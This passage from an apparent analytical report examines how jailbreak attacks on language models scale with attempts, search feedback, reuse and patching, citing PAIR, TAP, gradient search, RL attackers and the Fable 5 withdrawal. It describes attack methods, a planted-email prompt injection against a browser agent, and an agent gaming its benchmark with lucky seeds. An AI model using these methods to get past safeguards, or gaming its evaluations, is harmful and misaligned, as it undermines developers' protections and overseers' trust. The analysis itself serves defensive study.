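They tried this with three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. They also found that an attack that succeeds more often on the first attempt may do worse than another over many attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, making random changes to the text was at first less successful than using a model trained to write adversarial text, but became more successful within 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, by one judge's count, random changes had broken 93% of the requests and the trained model 75%.

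*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) allows for a minimum p above zero. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts follows a power law. If every request has at least some minimum chance of breaking on each attempt, that share behaves like k^−ν × e^(−μk), where μ is close to the minimum when the minimum is small. The power law dominates at first, and the exponential takes over once k is well above 1/μ. With a minimum of one in 1,000, the exponential factor is 0.37 after 1,000 attempts and 0.00005 after 10,000.

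In their experiments, plain requests gave a power law. When they added attack text produced by automated search, the curve for the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct bent downwards as the exponential formula predicts, while a stronger GPT model stayed on a power law. In their interpretation, the curve's shape depends on how strong the attack is relative to the safety training, because a strong enough attack leaves no request with a near-zero chance of success.

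Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed exponent and the floor. In this model, each request is protected by a barrier of height E, with p equal to e^−E. The heights follow a normal distribution, so p is log-normal. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than under a Beta distribution, because the density of p falls faster than any power of p near zero. As a result, the exponent keeps growing, roughly in proportion to log N. Biroli measured it rising from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Doubling the attempts lowers the unbroken share by 7% at an exponent of 0.1 and by 75% at an exponent of 2.

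To see how much the choice matters, take the log-normal curve with the values that Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It leaves 37% of requests unbroken after 100 attempts. A power law and a power law with a floor can start from the same point with almost the same slope. If the floor is at p = 1 in 10,000, the three forecasts for the unbroken share are:

| Attempts per request | Power law | Power law with a floor | Log-normal |
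|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 11% | 7.2% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.43% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 0.00006% | 0.007% |

A developer who had tested only 100 attempts could hardly tell these curves apart. If the log-normal curve was correct but the developer relied on the fixed exponent, they would overestimate by a factor of nine how many requests would still be unsuccessful after 10,000 attempts, and so underestimate the risk. The forecasts of Hughes and colleagues were also too low where the attack was most successful, which could be a milder case of the same problem.

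Biroli attributes the switch to an exponential to testing too few requests. Any finite set has a hardest request. That request accounts for almost all of the remaining average once the attacker has made many more attempts than 1/p for it, and the curve then becomes an ordinary exponential whatever distribution the requests came from. To check this, Biroli recalculated the curves for random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the switch came later in larger subsets. If the model had a floor on p, the switch would stop moving once the set was large enough. The experiment can't rule out a floor too low for 400 requests to reveal.

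The same explanation could cover the other reported cases. One of the 159 requests for Llama 3 8B was the hardest. Adding attack text raises p for the hardest request, so the switch happens after fewer attempts. An automated judge's false alarms can also produce a floor, since they make every request look breakable.

Biroli has the more demanding test of forecasting. From data on up to 100 attempts, the log-normal model predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on a larger one. The result for the smaller model is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two forecasts diverge only where fewer than one request in 1,000 remains unbroken, and the test had 400 requests. On the larger model, they diverge within a few hundred attempts. The log-normal model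 also did better under stricter judges and on requests left out of the fit.

These long runs used only two small open models, and Biroli mostly added random noise to the numbers the model uses to represent words, which an outside user can't do. A smaller check that changed the typed text instead supported the same form of distribution. Feng and colleagues used typed attacks and a commercial model but stopped at 1,000 attempts. The fixed exponent seems good enough for predicting ten times beyond the data but risky for a hundred times. Nobody has published a comparable test on the strongest current models, where hard requests may have a different distribution.

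In all three models, the attacker eventually breaks every request. The unbroken share would level off above zero only if p were exactly 0 for some requests. A language model alone never brings p to exactly 0, but an external filter can do so for a particular prompt by blocking it every time.

### When a hundred attempts are only one

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes that the N attempts are independent. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and the other 99 always repeat its outcome, the chance of success after 100 attempts is still 1%, but the formula gives 63%.

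Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this fault in their own experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*. One of their attacks always turned a given request into the same prompt, and they had set the target model to give its most likely answer with a fixed random seed. Their 100 attempts per request therefore differed only through small numerical effects in how the computer batched the work. Each recorded answer was genuine, so inspecting the answers did not reveal the fault. They then turned on random sampling and ran everything again.

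They recommend dividing the number of distinct answers to a request by the number of attempts. In their main corrected runs, the typical ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio doesn't always indicate a mistake, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time. A high ratio shows only that the texts differ, since a hundred differently worded refusals could all follow from one fixed safety decision.

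The effect of repeating a prompt depends on which part of the system varies. Zhang and colleagues compared SAGE, a defence in which the model judges the request while writing its answer, with defences that use a separate screening model. SAGE's verdict is a random draw, so an attacker who repeats the same prompt gets a new verdict each time. An attacker blocked by a separate classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt has to change the wording.

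On the model Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts, but the attacker still broke 12 of 100 requests within 100 attempts each. A separate classifier stopped only 95.6% of attempts and let the attacker break 10 requests. Of the 10,000 attempts against each defence, about 20 got past SAGE and about 440 got past the classifier. If every attempt had had the same 4.4% chance of getting past the classifier, the attacker would have broken about 99 of the 100 requests. Instead, the classifier's failures were concentrated on a few requests, as in the uneven set at the start of this section, while SAGE's much smaller number of failures was spread over slightly more requests. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the defences, but the results show that the share of attempts stopped is a poor guide to how many requests an attacker will break.

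### The comparison with guessing a key

Each bit added to a key doubles the work of guessing it. All keys of a given length are equally hard to guess, so a single number can measure the difficulty for all of them.

Repeating a single request works much like guessing a key. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of success, so halving p adds one bit of work. Across a set of requests, the work varies. In the best-of-N experiment on GPT-4o, 100 attempts were enough for about half the requests, which is less than 7 bits if an attempt counts as one operation. Some of the others had still not succeeded after 10,000 attempts, or more than 13 bits. Raising the number of guesses at a 128-bit key from 100 to 10,000 would still leave the chance of finding it at about 3 in 10^35.

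If Anthropic had made every request ten times harder to break on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10,000 attempts would have broken roughly 63% of the requests instead of 78%. The real experiment reached 63% after 1,000 attempts. Reaching 78% would have taken 100,000 attempts. Adding three or four bits to a cryptographic key provides the same factor of ten for every key, whereas a developer's improvements may lower the chance that an attempt succeeds more for some requests than for others.

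Attackers have more difficulty checking a language model's answers than checking guessed keys. A program can usually test a key immediately, but a fluent answer to a dangerous question may be wrong, and an attacker without expertise may not notice. Best-of-N success rates don't include the work of checking answers.

The value of p also depends on the method of attack. Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with a long prefix of examples in which a model complied with harmful requests. The prefix alone broke 6.3% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding it to the random changes cut the number of attempts needed to break 74% of the requests from about 6,000 to 274, which removed about 4.5 bits of protection.

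## Search guided by the model's responses

Hughes and colleagues altered their requests at random, without using the model's responses to earlier attempts. An attacker who can tell which failed attempts came close to succeeding may need far fewer tries.

### Guessing a code one byte at a time

A 16-byte authentication code has 2^128 possible values. If the program that checks it only accepts or rejects, a forger may have to try nearly all of them. But suppose the program compares the two codes byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with more correct bytes at the start then takes slightly longer to fail. By timing the rejections, the forger can find the first byte in at most 256 guesses, then each later byte in the same way. The whole code takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, or 2^12. Doubling the code's length would only double this number, whereas it would square the number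 of guesses needed without timing.

Similarly, there are 50,000^20, or about 2^312, possible strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If an attacker could judge each position separately, they could find the right token for every position with 20 × 50,000 = one million trials, or about 2^20.

A real jailbreak search differs from both calculations. The tokens interact, so one that helps in one string may do nothing in another, and the attacker may have to revisit positions. But many strings may work. If one string in a billion did, blind guessing would take about a billion trials, however many strings there were. The feedback in real searches falls somewhere between a single yes or no for the whole string and a yes or no for each token. Because the attacker needs only one of the working strings, some searches take well under a million trials.

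A guided search needs some measure that improves before the attack succeeds. When nearly every attempt fails, learning only that an attempt failed rules out little more than the string just tried. Yes-or-no feedback would be enough if each answer ruled out half of the remaining strings, since 312 answers could then, in principle, single out one string among 2^312.

*LLM Jailbreak Oracle* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches a model's possible answers to a fixed prompt. With ten candidate tokens at each step, there are 10^20 possible answers of 20 tokens, too many to check individually. The program therefore scores unfinished answers and concentrates on the most promising ones.

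### Gradients from open weights

How much an attacker can learn from a failed attempt depends on their access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines white-box access as having the model's weights and being able to inspect every step of its computation. It defines black-box access as being able only to send inputs and see what comes back, which may be just the text or may include the probabilities of possible outputs.

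*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known white-box attack. A program searches for 20 tokens that, when added to a harmful request, raise the probability that the model will begin its answer by agreeing to help. This probability may be tiny at first, but it changes slightly whenever a token changes, which lets the program measure progress even while the model still refuses. The model's gradients estimate the effect of every possible token swap at once, so the program only needs to test the promising ones.

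The program tests 512 swaps in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in total, and keeps the best one from each round. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, testing every single-token swap in every round would take 500 million tests, about 2,000 times as many.

The attack made Vicuna-7B, a small open model, comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests, and Llama-2-7B-Chat with 56 of 100. An older method succeeded on 45 with Llama 2, using the same number of tests. The main difference was that the older method chose which position to change before each round, whereas the attack considered all 20.

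Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) ran the same attack on different requests, with an automatic judge they chose because it raised few false alarms. They reported success on 56% of requests for Vicuna-13B and only 2% for Llama 2.

### Attackers that read the refusals

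Chao and colleagues also had one language model attack another. In their method, PAIR, the attacker model writes a prompt, reads the target's response and a judge's verdict, and writes a new version. PAIR needs only the target's text responses and sends the target at most 90 queries for each harmful request, in 30 separate conversations of three attempts each.

PAIR found jailbreaks for 88% of 100 requests on Vicuna-13B, 48% on GPT-4, 4% on Llama 2 and none on Claude 2. Successful runs on GPT-4 took an average of 24 queries, while failed runs used all 90 queries allowed. Counting both, the attacker sent about 121 queries for every jailbreak it found.

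Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into a tree search called TAP. The attacker model writes several variations of each prompt, and an evaluator model discards any that have drifted off topic before they reach the target. The evaluator then scores the target's responses, and the search continues from the most promising prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge:

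| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries | TAP: success | TAP: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

When the researchers judged the answers themselves, TAP's success rate was lower, at 74% on GPT-4 and 42% on Claude 3 Opus.

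On GPT-4 Turbo, both additions to PAIR raised the success rate. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests, with an average of 22.5 queries. With only one variation per prompt, it succeeded on 48%, even though repeated runs brought the average to 33.1 queries. When off-topic prompts were not removed, it succeeded on 72% and averaged 55.4 queries. Removing those prompts requires some computation by the attacker but no queries to the target.

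The attacker also needs a reliable evaluator. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 in that role, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, because the weaker evaluator repeatedly marked failed attempts as successes, which ended the search too soon.

These attacks use far fewer trials than gradient search, which uses 256,000, but feedback explains only part of the difference. An attacker model can already write fluent English and use some persuasion, so it searches among requests that a person might make, which are a minute fraction of all strings. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR was most likely to succeed on the first or second attempt in a conversation, and the attacker model writes the first attempt before receiving any response from the target.

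### Attackers that learn from many attempts

PAIR and TAP start from scratch with each request. Reinforcement learning can carry over what the attacker model learns to later requests, because it adjusts that model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Nasr and colleagues used this method for adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted against the defence they face. For each request, their attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts, or 160 attempts in total, with a score after each attempt. On HarmBench requests, the attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a protective system prompt optimised by computer, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a form of safety training.

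This attacker had a lot of help. It read the methods section of the paper describing each defence, and its score included the probability the target model assigned to a chosen harmful text, which users of a commercial chatbot don't normally see. The attacker also took time to improve. Against a third defence, its early attempts all scored badly, but once it found a few that partly worked, it refined them quickly.

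Human attackers still did better in the same study. On a selected set of tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a competition collectively succeeded on every test. The comparison is between one program and the combined results of more than 500 people.

OpenAI trained a similar attacker to test the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which can click and type on web pages for its user. Its attacks were prompt injections, instructions hidden in a web page or email to make an AI system obey the attacker instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker can test an injection in a simulator and read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions before revising it. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the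 user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI gave no success rates, so the value of the extra feedback is unknown.

### Agents that write new search algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that improve the search method itself. The researchers gave coding agents a library of 33 published attack algorithms and their results. An agent writes a new algorithm, runs it within a fixed computing budget, studies the result and tries again. All these algorithms need access to the target model's weights.

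One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The test used 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and allowed 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations per attack. The best published algorithm got 19 of the 40 requests past the classifier (48%). Claude Opus 4.6 developed attack algorithms in two separate runs of 100 experiments, and its best ones got 30 and 32 requests past it (75% and 80%). To get a harmful answer, an attacker would still have to jailbreak the model the classifier protects.

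In another experiment, the agents developed algorithms for forcing small models to output random tokens. These algorithms also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection. The best of them made it output a planted word in all 50 tests, while the best published algorithm, after automated tuning, succeeded in 82%.

The agents mostly recombined known techniques and adjusted their settings. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse when it started with only one published algorithm instead of 33. Late in one run, it began to game the test, for example by searching for lucky random seeds, which did not help on new requests.

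Here, a hundred automated experiments were enough to find a better attack on an unchanged target, with the same computing budget per attack. A developer who measures resistance with today's published algorithms may therefore overestimate the work an attacker needs to do.

### Nearly 8,000 requests to Claude models

Most of the models in the PAIR and TAP experiments are now old. In June 2026, Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested two much newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. The study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults and fraud to malware and child exploitation. The attacker was an open-weight model without safety refusals, with access only to the targets' text responses.

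Franco ran four types of attack. TAP had three steps, and PAIR had up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel conversations. A persuasion attack reworded each request once, without feedback, and a set of fixed disguises included codes and role-play templates. A fast automatic scorer flagged possible successes, and an answer counted only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated it harmful. The success rates are shares of attempts:

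| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (partial coverage) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The judges never saw answers that the scorer missed, so the true rates could be higher. The measured rates also depend on how strict the panel is. For TAP and persuasion together, requiring all five judges to agree would cut the rate for Fable 5 from 2.7% to 0.8%. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less certain because Franco used a newer attacker model for it.

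About half of TAP's successes came at the first of its three steps. Franco lists 477 successes against Fable 5, of which 247 (52%) came at that step. The 52% is approximate because the panel confirmed only 393 successes, and Franco doesn't explain the difference. The share for Fable 5.1 was similar, at 364 of 670. If the program followed the original TAP algorithm, it sent at most three prompts per request at the first step, nine at the second and 12 at the third, so about half the successes came from an eighth of the maximum number of prompts.

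Franco groups TAP with the adaptive attacks, but TAP's first step has no responses to adapt to. That step still found several times as many jailbreaks on Fable 5 as the persuasion attack did, probably in part because it tried up to three wordings instead of one. Different instructions to the attacker model may explain the rest. Feedback could have contributed only to the successes at the second and third steps.

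### What early success says about larger budgets

Franco concludes that extra iterations help the attacker little, which seems right for a few more rounds of the same attack. PAIR, which had up to 12 rounds against Opus 4.8, also found most of its jailbreaks in the first two. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR did worse in conversations of more than 50 rounds, because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself.

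Even when the yield is falling, though, a much larger budget could still add many successes. The best-of-N attack also gained less from each additional attempt as the easy requests ran out, but it was still succeeding on new requests after thousands of attempts. Franco's TAP runs ended after three steps, so they don't show whether hundreds of steps would have succeeded on the remaining requests.

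Additional computation may also help more when the attacker can learn from it. The attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained scored poorly at first and well later, and the strongest algorithm against GPT-OSS-Safeguard came from the last of 100 experiments. Someone with a large budget would probably get better results by improving the attacker than by running longer conversations with the same one.

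How much a larger budget helps also depends on what the attacker wants. If any harmful answer will do, the most efficient plan is to try many requests briefly and keep the ones that work quickly. An attacker who wants one particular answer can't switch to an easier request and may need the larger budget.

Franco counted a success whenever any prompt got a harmful answer to the request in question, and didn't test whether the successful prompts worked on other requests. The 393 successes against Fable 5 could therefore come from 393 different prompts, each useful only once. This means the success rates don't measure universal jailbreaks, which are single reusable inputs that work on most harmful requests in a domain. A dangerous project might need answers to ten separate questions. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of getting all ten would be about one in 10 trillion. That figure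 greatly understates the attacker's chances, because real questions on one subject are unlikely to be independent and an attacker would keep trying. But it shows why breaking 5% of scattered requests is a much smaller achievement than having one prompt that works on nearly all of them.

### What a defender can withhold

A developer can keep the weights private, which rules out gradient search directly on the model. It can also hide output probabilities and classifier scores. Nasr and colleagues say that a pass-or-fail score gives their search algorithm no way to measure progress and essentially makes the search random.

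A result from Mehrotra and colleagues seems to contradict this. TAP succeeded on 86% of requests when their evaluator gave yes-or-no scores and 84% when it gave scores out of ten, with about the same number of queries. This is probably because the attacker model could still read the target's responses. When a refusal includes an objection to one part of a request, the attacker can see which part to change, whatever the score. Nasr and colleagues used the target's text for the same purpose.

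Hiding scores therefore does little unless the refusals are also uninformative, such as the same short message every time or an empty response. Fable 5 gave an empty response to 44% of the prompts in the TAP and persuasion attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP prompts that did get a response, the success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco infers that Fable 5's advantage under TAP comes mostly from declining to answer. But an empty response is also a failure for the attacker, so the 5.0% success rate for all attempts better describes how hard the model is to break. However, when refusals are unexplained, honest users whom the system blocks by mistake can't tell what to change.

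An attacker can always see whether an attack got an answer, and that can be enough when there are only a few options to compare. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) collected 70 known jailbreaks. Their algorithm tries one on each request, records whether it worked, and increasingly favours the more successful ones. With their 9,036 training requests, this takes about 9,000 queries, whereas testing every jailbreak on every request would take about 630,000. The attack reached an average success rate of up to 97% on 15 open-weight models. Knowing only whether each attempt worked is enough here because some of the 70 jailbreaks succeed often, unlike nearly all of the 2^312 strings.

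Keeping the design of a defence secret also seems to help only a little. Nasr and colleagues used their search to attack MELON, a defence against prompt injection, and succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how it works and 95% of the time with that knowledge. Seeing the model's reasoning traces may help an attacker more than knowing the defence's design. OpenAI doesn't show these traces to outside users, and expects this to help its internal attacker find weaknesses first.

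Finally, a developer can limit the number of tries by slowing down or banning accounts that send suspicious prompts. A ban after ten such prompts would stop an attacker that needs 160 attempts per request, unless the attacker could keep opening new accounts. The ban would come too late to stop most of the jailbreaks that TAP found at its first step. It also wouldn't interrupt a search that runs on the attacker's own copy of an open-weight model, because the developer sees none of the failed attempts.

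## Reusing one successful attack on many requests, models and users

An attacker pays for a search once, and anyone can then copy the result. If a universal jailbreak costs $400 to find and 1,000 people use it, the search costs 40 cents per person, or 4 cents per question if each person asks ten. With n uses, each use costs C/n + c, where C is the cost of the search and c is the cost of sending the prompt. As n grows, the cost per use approaches c. Sharing the search among 1,000 users reduces each user's work factor by about 10 bits.

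Most users never need to search for an attack of their own. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) simulates the jailbreaks people might use from day to day, and assumes that novices pick a prompt from a public website with probability proportional to its net votes.

A jailbreak is much more useful to share than a stolen encryption key. It works for everyone who uses the same model, because they all share its weights and safeguards. A stolen key decrypts only one user's data, and finding it doesn't make the next user's key easier to find. The owner can also replace the key, although this won't protect data the thief has already read. A jailbreak is more like the flaw in WEP's checksum, which let attackers alter messages on any network that used WEP, whatever its key.

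Proposals for rating the severity of jailbreaks take copying into account. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, recommends considering how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scale gives any technique that is already public the full score for "discoverability".

### One prompt for a whole domain

How much an attacker saves also depends on how many requests a jailbreak works on. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 mostly public techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 generated at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as biological threats or cyberattacks.

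On Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the red-teamer's were universal. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks and 231 of the red-teamer's were. The random ones tended to work in a single domain, while many more of the red-teamer's worked in three or more. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search cost about $58, or about 6 cents per user if split among 1,000 users.

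### Moving an attack to another model

An attacker who can't access a commercial model's weights can run a gradient search on an open model, as Zou and colleagues did in 2023, and send the resulting text to the commercial one. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) called this a major vulnerability, because no black-box method could then produce universal jailbreaks for the largest models. The UK's AI Security Institute developed such a method in February 2026, according to CNAS, so a skilled attacker no longer has to transfer attacks from an open model.

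Measured transfer rates vary widely. In *ICON* (2026), prompts that had already broken Claude 4.5 worked 95.9% of the time on GPT-4o and 92.3% on Llama 4. But when Shukla and colleagues moved their attacks from open-weight models to commercial ones, only 21% succeeded in a preliminary test. *JailBound* (2026) reports 20.8% for attacks built on a small open model and sent to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The direction of transfer probably explains much of the difference, because a prompt that breaks a well-defended model has a good chance against a weaker one, while one developed on a weak model may fail against a stronger model or its classifiers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, found that some attacks succeeded more often on the new target than on the model they were built for, which makes sense if the new target was easier to break. A low transfer rate is only a modest obstacle to someone with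 a large collection of attacks, who can try them all and pay only for the queries.

The models in these tests differed in size, data and safety training all at once. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested models that were as similar as possible. They started with 75 small models that another group had pretrained, three on each of 25 datasets, where the three differed only in random seed. They safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, then sent 3,212 jailbreak prompts to all 150 resulting models.

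Of the prompts that worked at least nine times in ten on one model, 75.0% also worked that reliably on another model from the same pretraining run. This fell to 60.9% when the second model came from a different run on the same data, and to 58.7% when the data also differed. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs.

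The 27% makes transfer look worse than it is, because an attacker needs only a template that works, not the best one. The tenth of prompts that worked most often on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. These percentages may not hold for commercial models, because the tested models had at most 1 billion parameters and the automatic judge missed many refusals.

### New versions of the same model

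FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 found that the model refused every direct harmful request. FAR.AI also tried a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak worked without changes and had a 100% success rate across the domains tested. Reusing it took about 15 minutes, compared with 45 and 150 minutes for two other attacks, which succeeded 99.6% of the time.

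Fewer old attacks have worked on Anthropic's more recent models. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tests each new model against its catalogue of known jailbreaks. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The count for Fable 5 is a minimum because Anthropic withdrew the model before 0DIN had finished testing. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say how many requests each jailbreak covered.

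A newer version isn't always harder to break. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. For biological threats, ten of the red-teamer's attacks were universal on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### What a patch removes

A developer that hosts its own model can respond to a known jailbreak by retraining the model or a safeguard classifier. This patch can make every copy of the old attack useless, much as replacing a cryptographic key makes copies of the old key useless. But a new key is random, so nothing the attacker learned about the old key helps, and finding the new one takes the full work factor again. After a patch, the attacker still knows what kind of attack worked, which may make the next one easier to find.

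Updates to GPT-3.5 in 2023 had this weakness. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected jailbreaks from online communities and tested them on three versions of the model. The prompts from the major communities worked about equally well on the March and June versions, but on the November version about 71% of them had success rates below 10%. The November version refused even harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, when they came with these prompts. OpenAI seems to have taught it to recognise the prompts themselves, whatever the request. Three prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

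*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) compared handwritten jailbreaks with an automated search on the same three versions. The handwritten jailbreaks became less effective, while the search, which made new prompts for each version, stayed above 80%. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) describes a similar pattern after a February 2024 update, when most attacks weakened but the search methods PAIR and TAP stayed fairly stable.

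If 2^180 strings break a model, as in the earlier example, blocking a million of them makes no noticeable difference. Even a patch that blocked all but one in a million would leave about 2^160. The value of a patch therefore depends on how much harder it makes finding one of the remaining strings.

To block a whole class of attacks, a developer has to generalise from the examples it has seen. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one example of each of six attack strategies. They had a language model write 1,000 imitations per strategy and retrained an input classifier on them. The success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants the classifier hadn't seen, such as requests in Morse code when the training examples used other codes, it fell by a factor of more than 15.

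If those factors applied equally to every attempt, the patch would add about 8 bits of work for someone repeating the old attack and about 4 bits for someone varying it. The 4-bit figure probably overstates the protection, because Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance and did not search for weaknesses in the retrained classifier.

In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, 61% of the most reliable prompts remained reliable after the model was pretrained again from a new random seed, compared with 75% when only the order of the safety examples changed. Pretraining again is therefore a poor substitute for drawing a new key. Chang and colleagues cite a group that needed about 15,000 GPU-hours to pretrain each model with 7 billion parameters, whereas generating a new key takes almost no compute.

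Finding another jailbreak takes longer on some models than on others, and the time can increase. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, Davies said that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, but that the testers still broke every system.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government learned of their report. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department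 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* called it narrow, saying it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight other models the company tested could do the same. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which relies largely on unnamed officials, reported that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic gave more technical detail,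 but it also had an interest in restoring its product.

Over about the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to do so, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

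The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a patch will usually be less effective against variants. Converting the figure into a work factor would also require knowing whether repeated attempts are independent.

Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But CNAS notes that the AI Security Institute had needed only hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer tasks. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks, and it stores Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to help detect and stop them.

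### How disclosure affects an attack's lifetime

Patching a jailbreak quickly raises its cost per use. A $400 search works out to 40 cents per use if the jailbreak is patched after 1,000 uses, but $4 if it is patched after 100. Attackers can keep a jailbreak secret to make it last longer, but then fewer people share the cost. Researchers who find one can help get it patched sooner by telling the developer.

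Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that current rules make jailbreaks too difficult to report. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

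OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem. The agreements don't clearly allow researchers to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, so a jailbreak may keep working on that model after the first company has patched it. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no confidentiality agreement, and researchers who use it may inform other companies.

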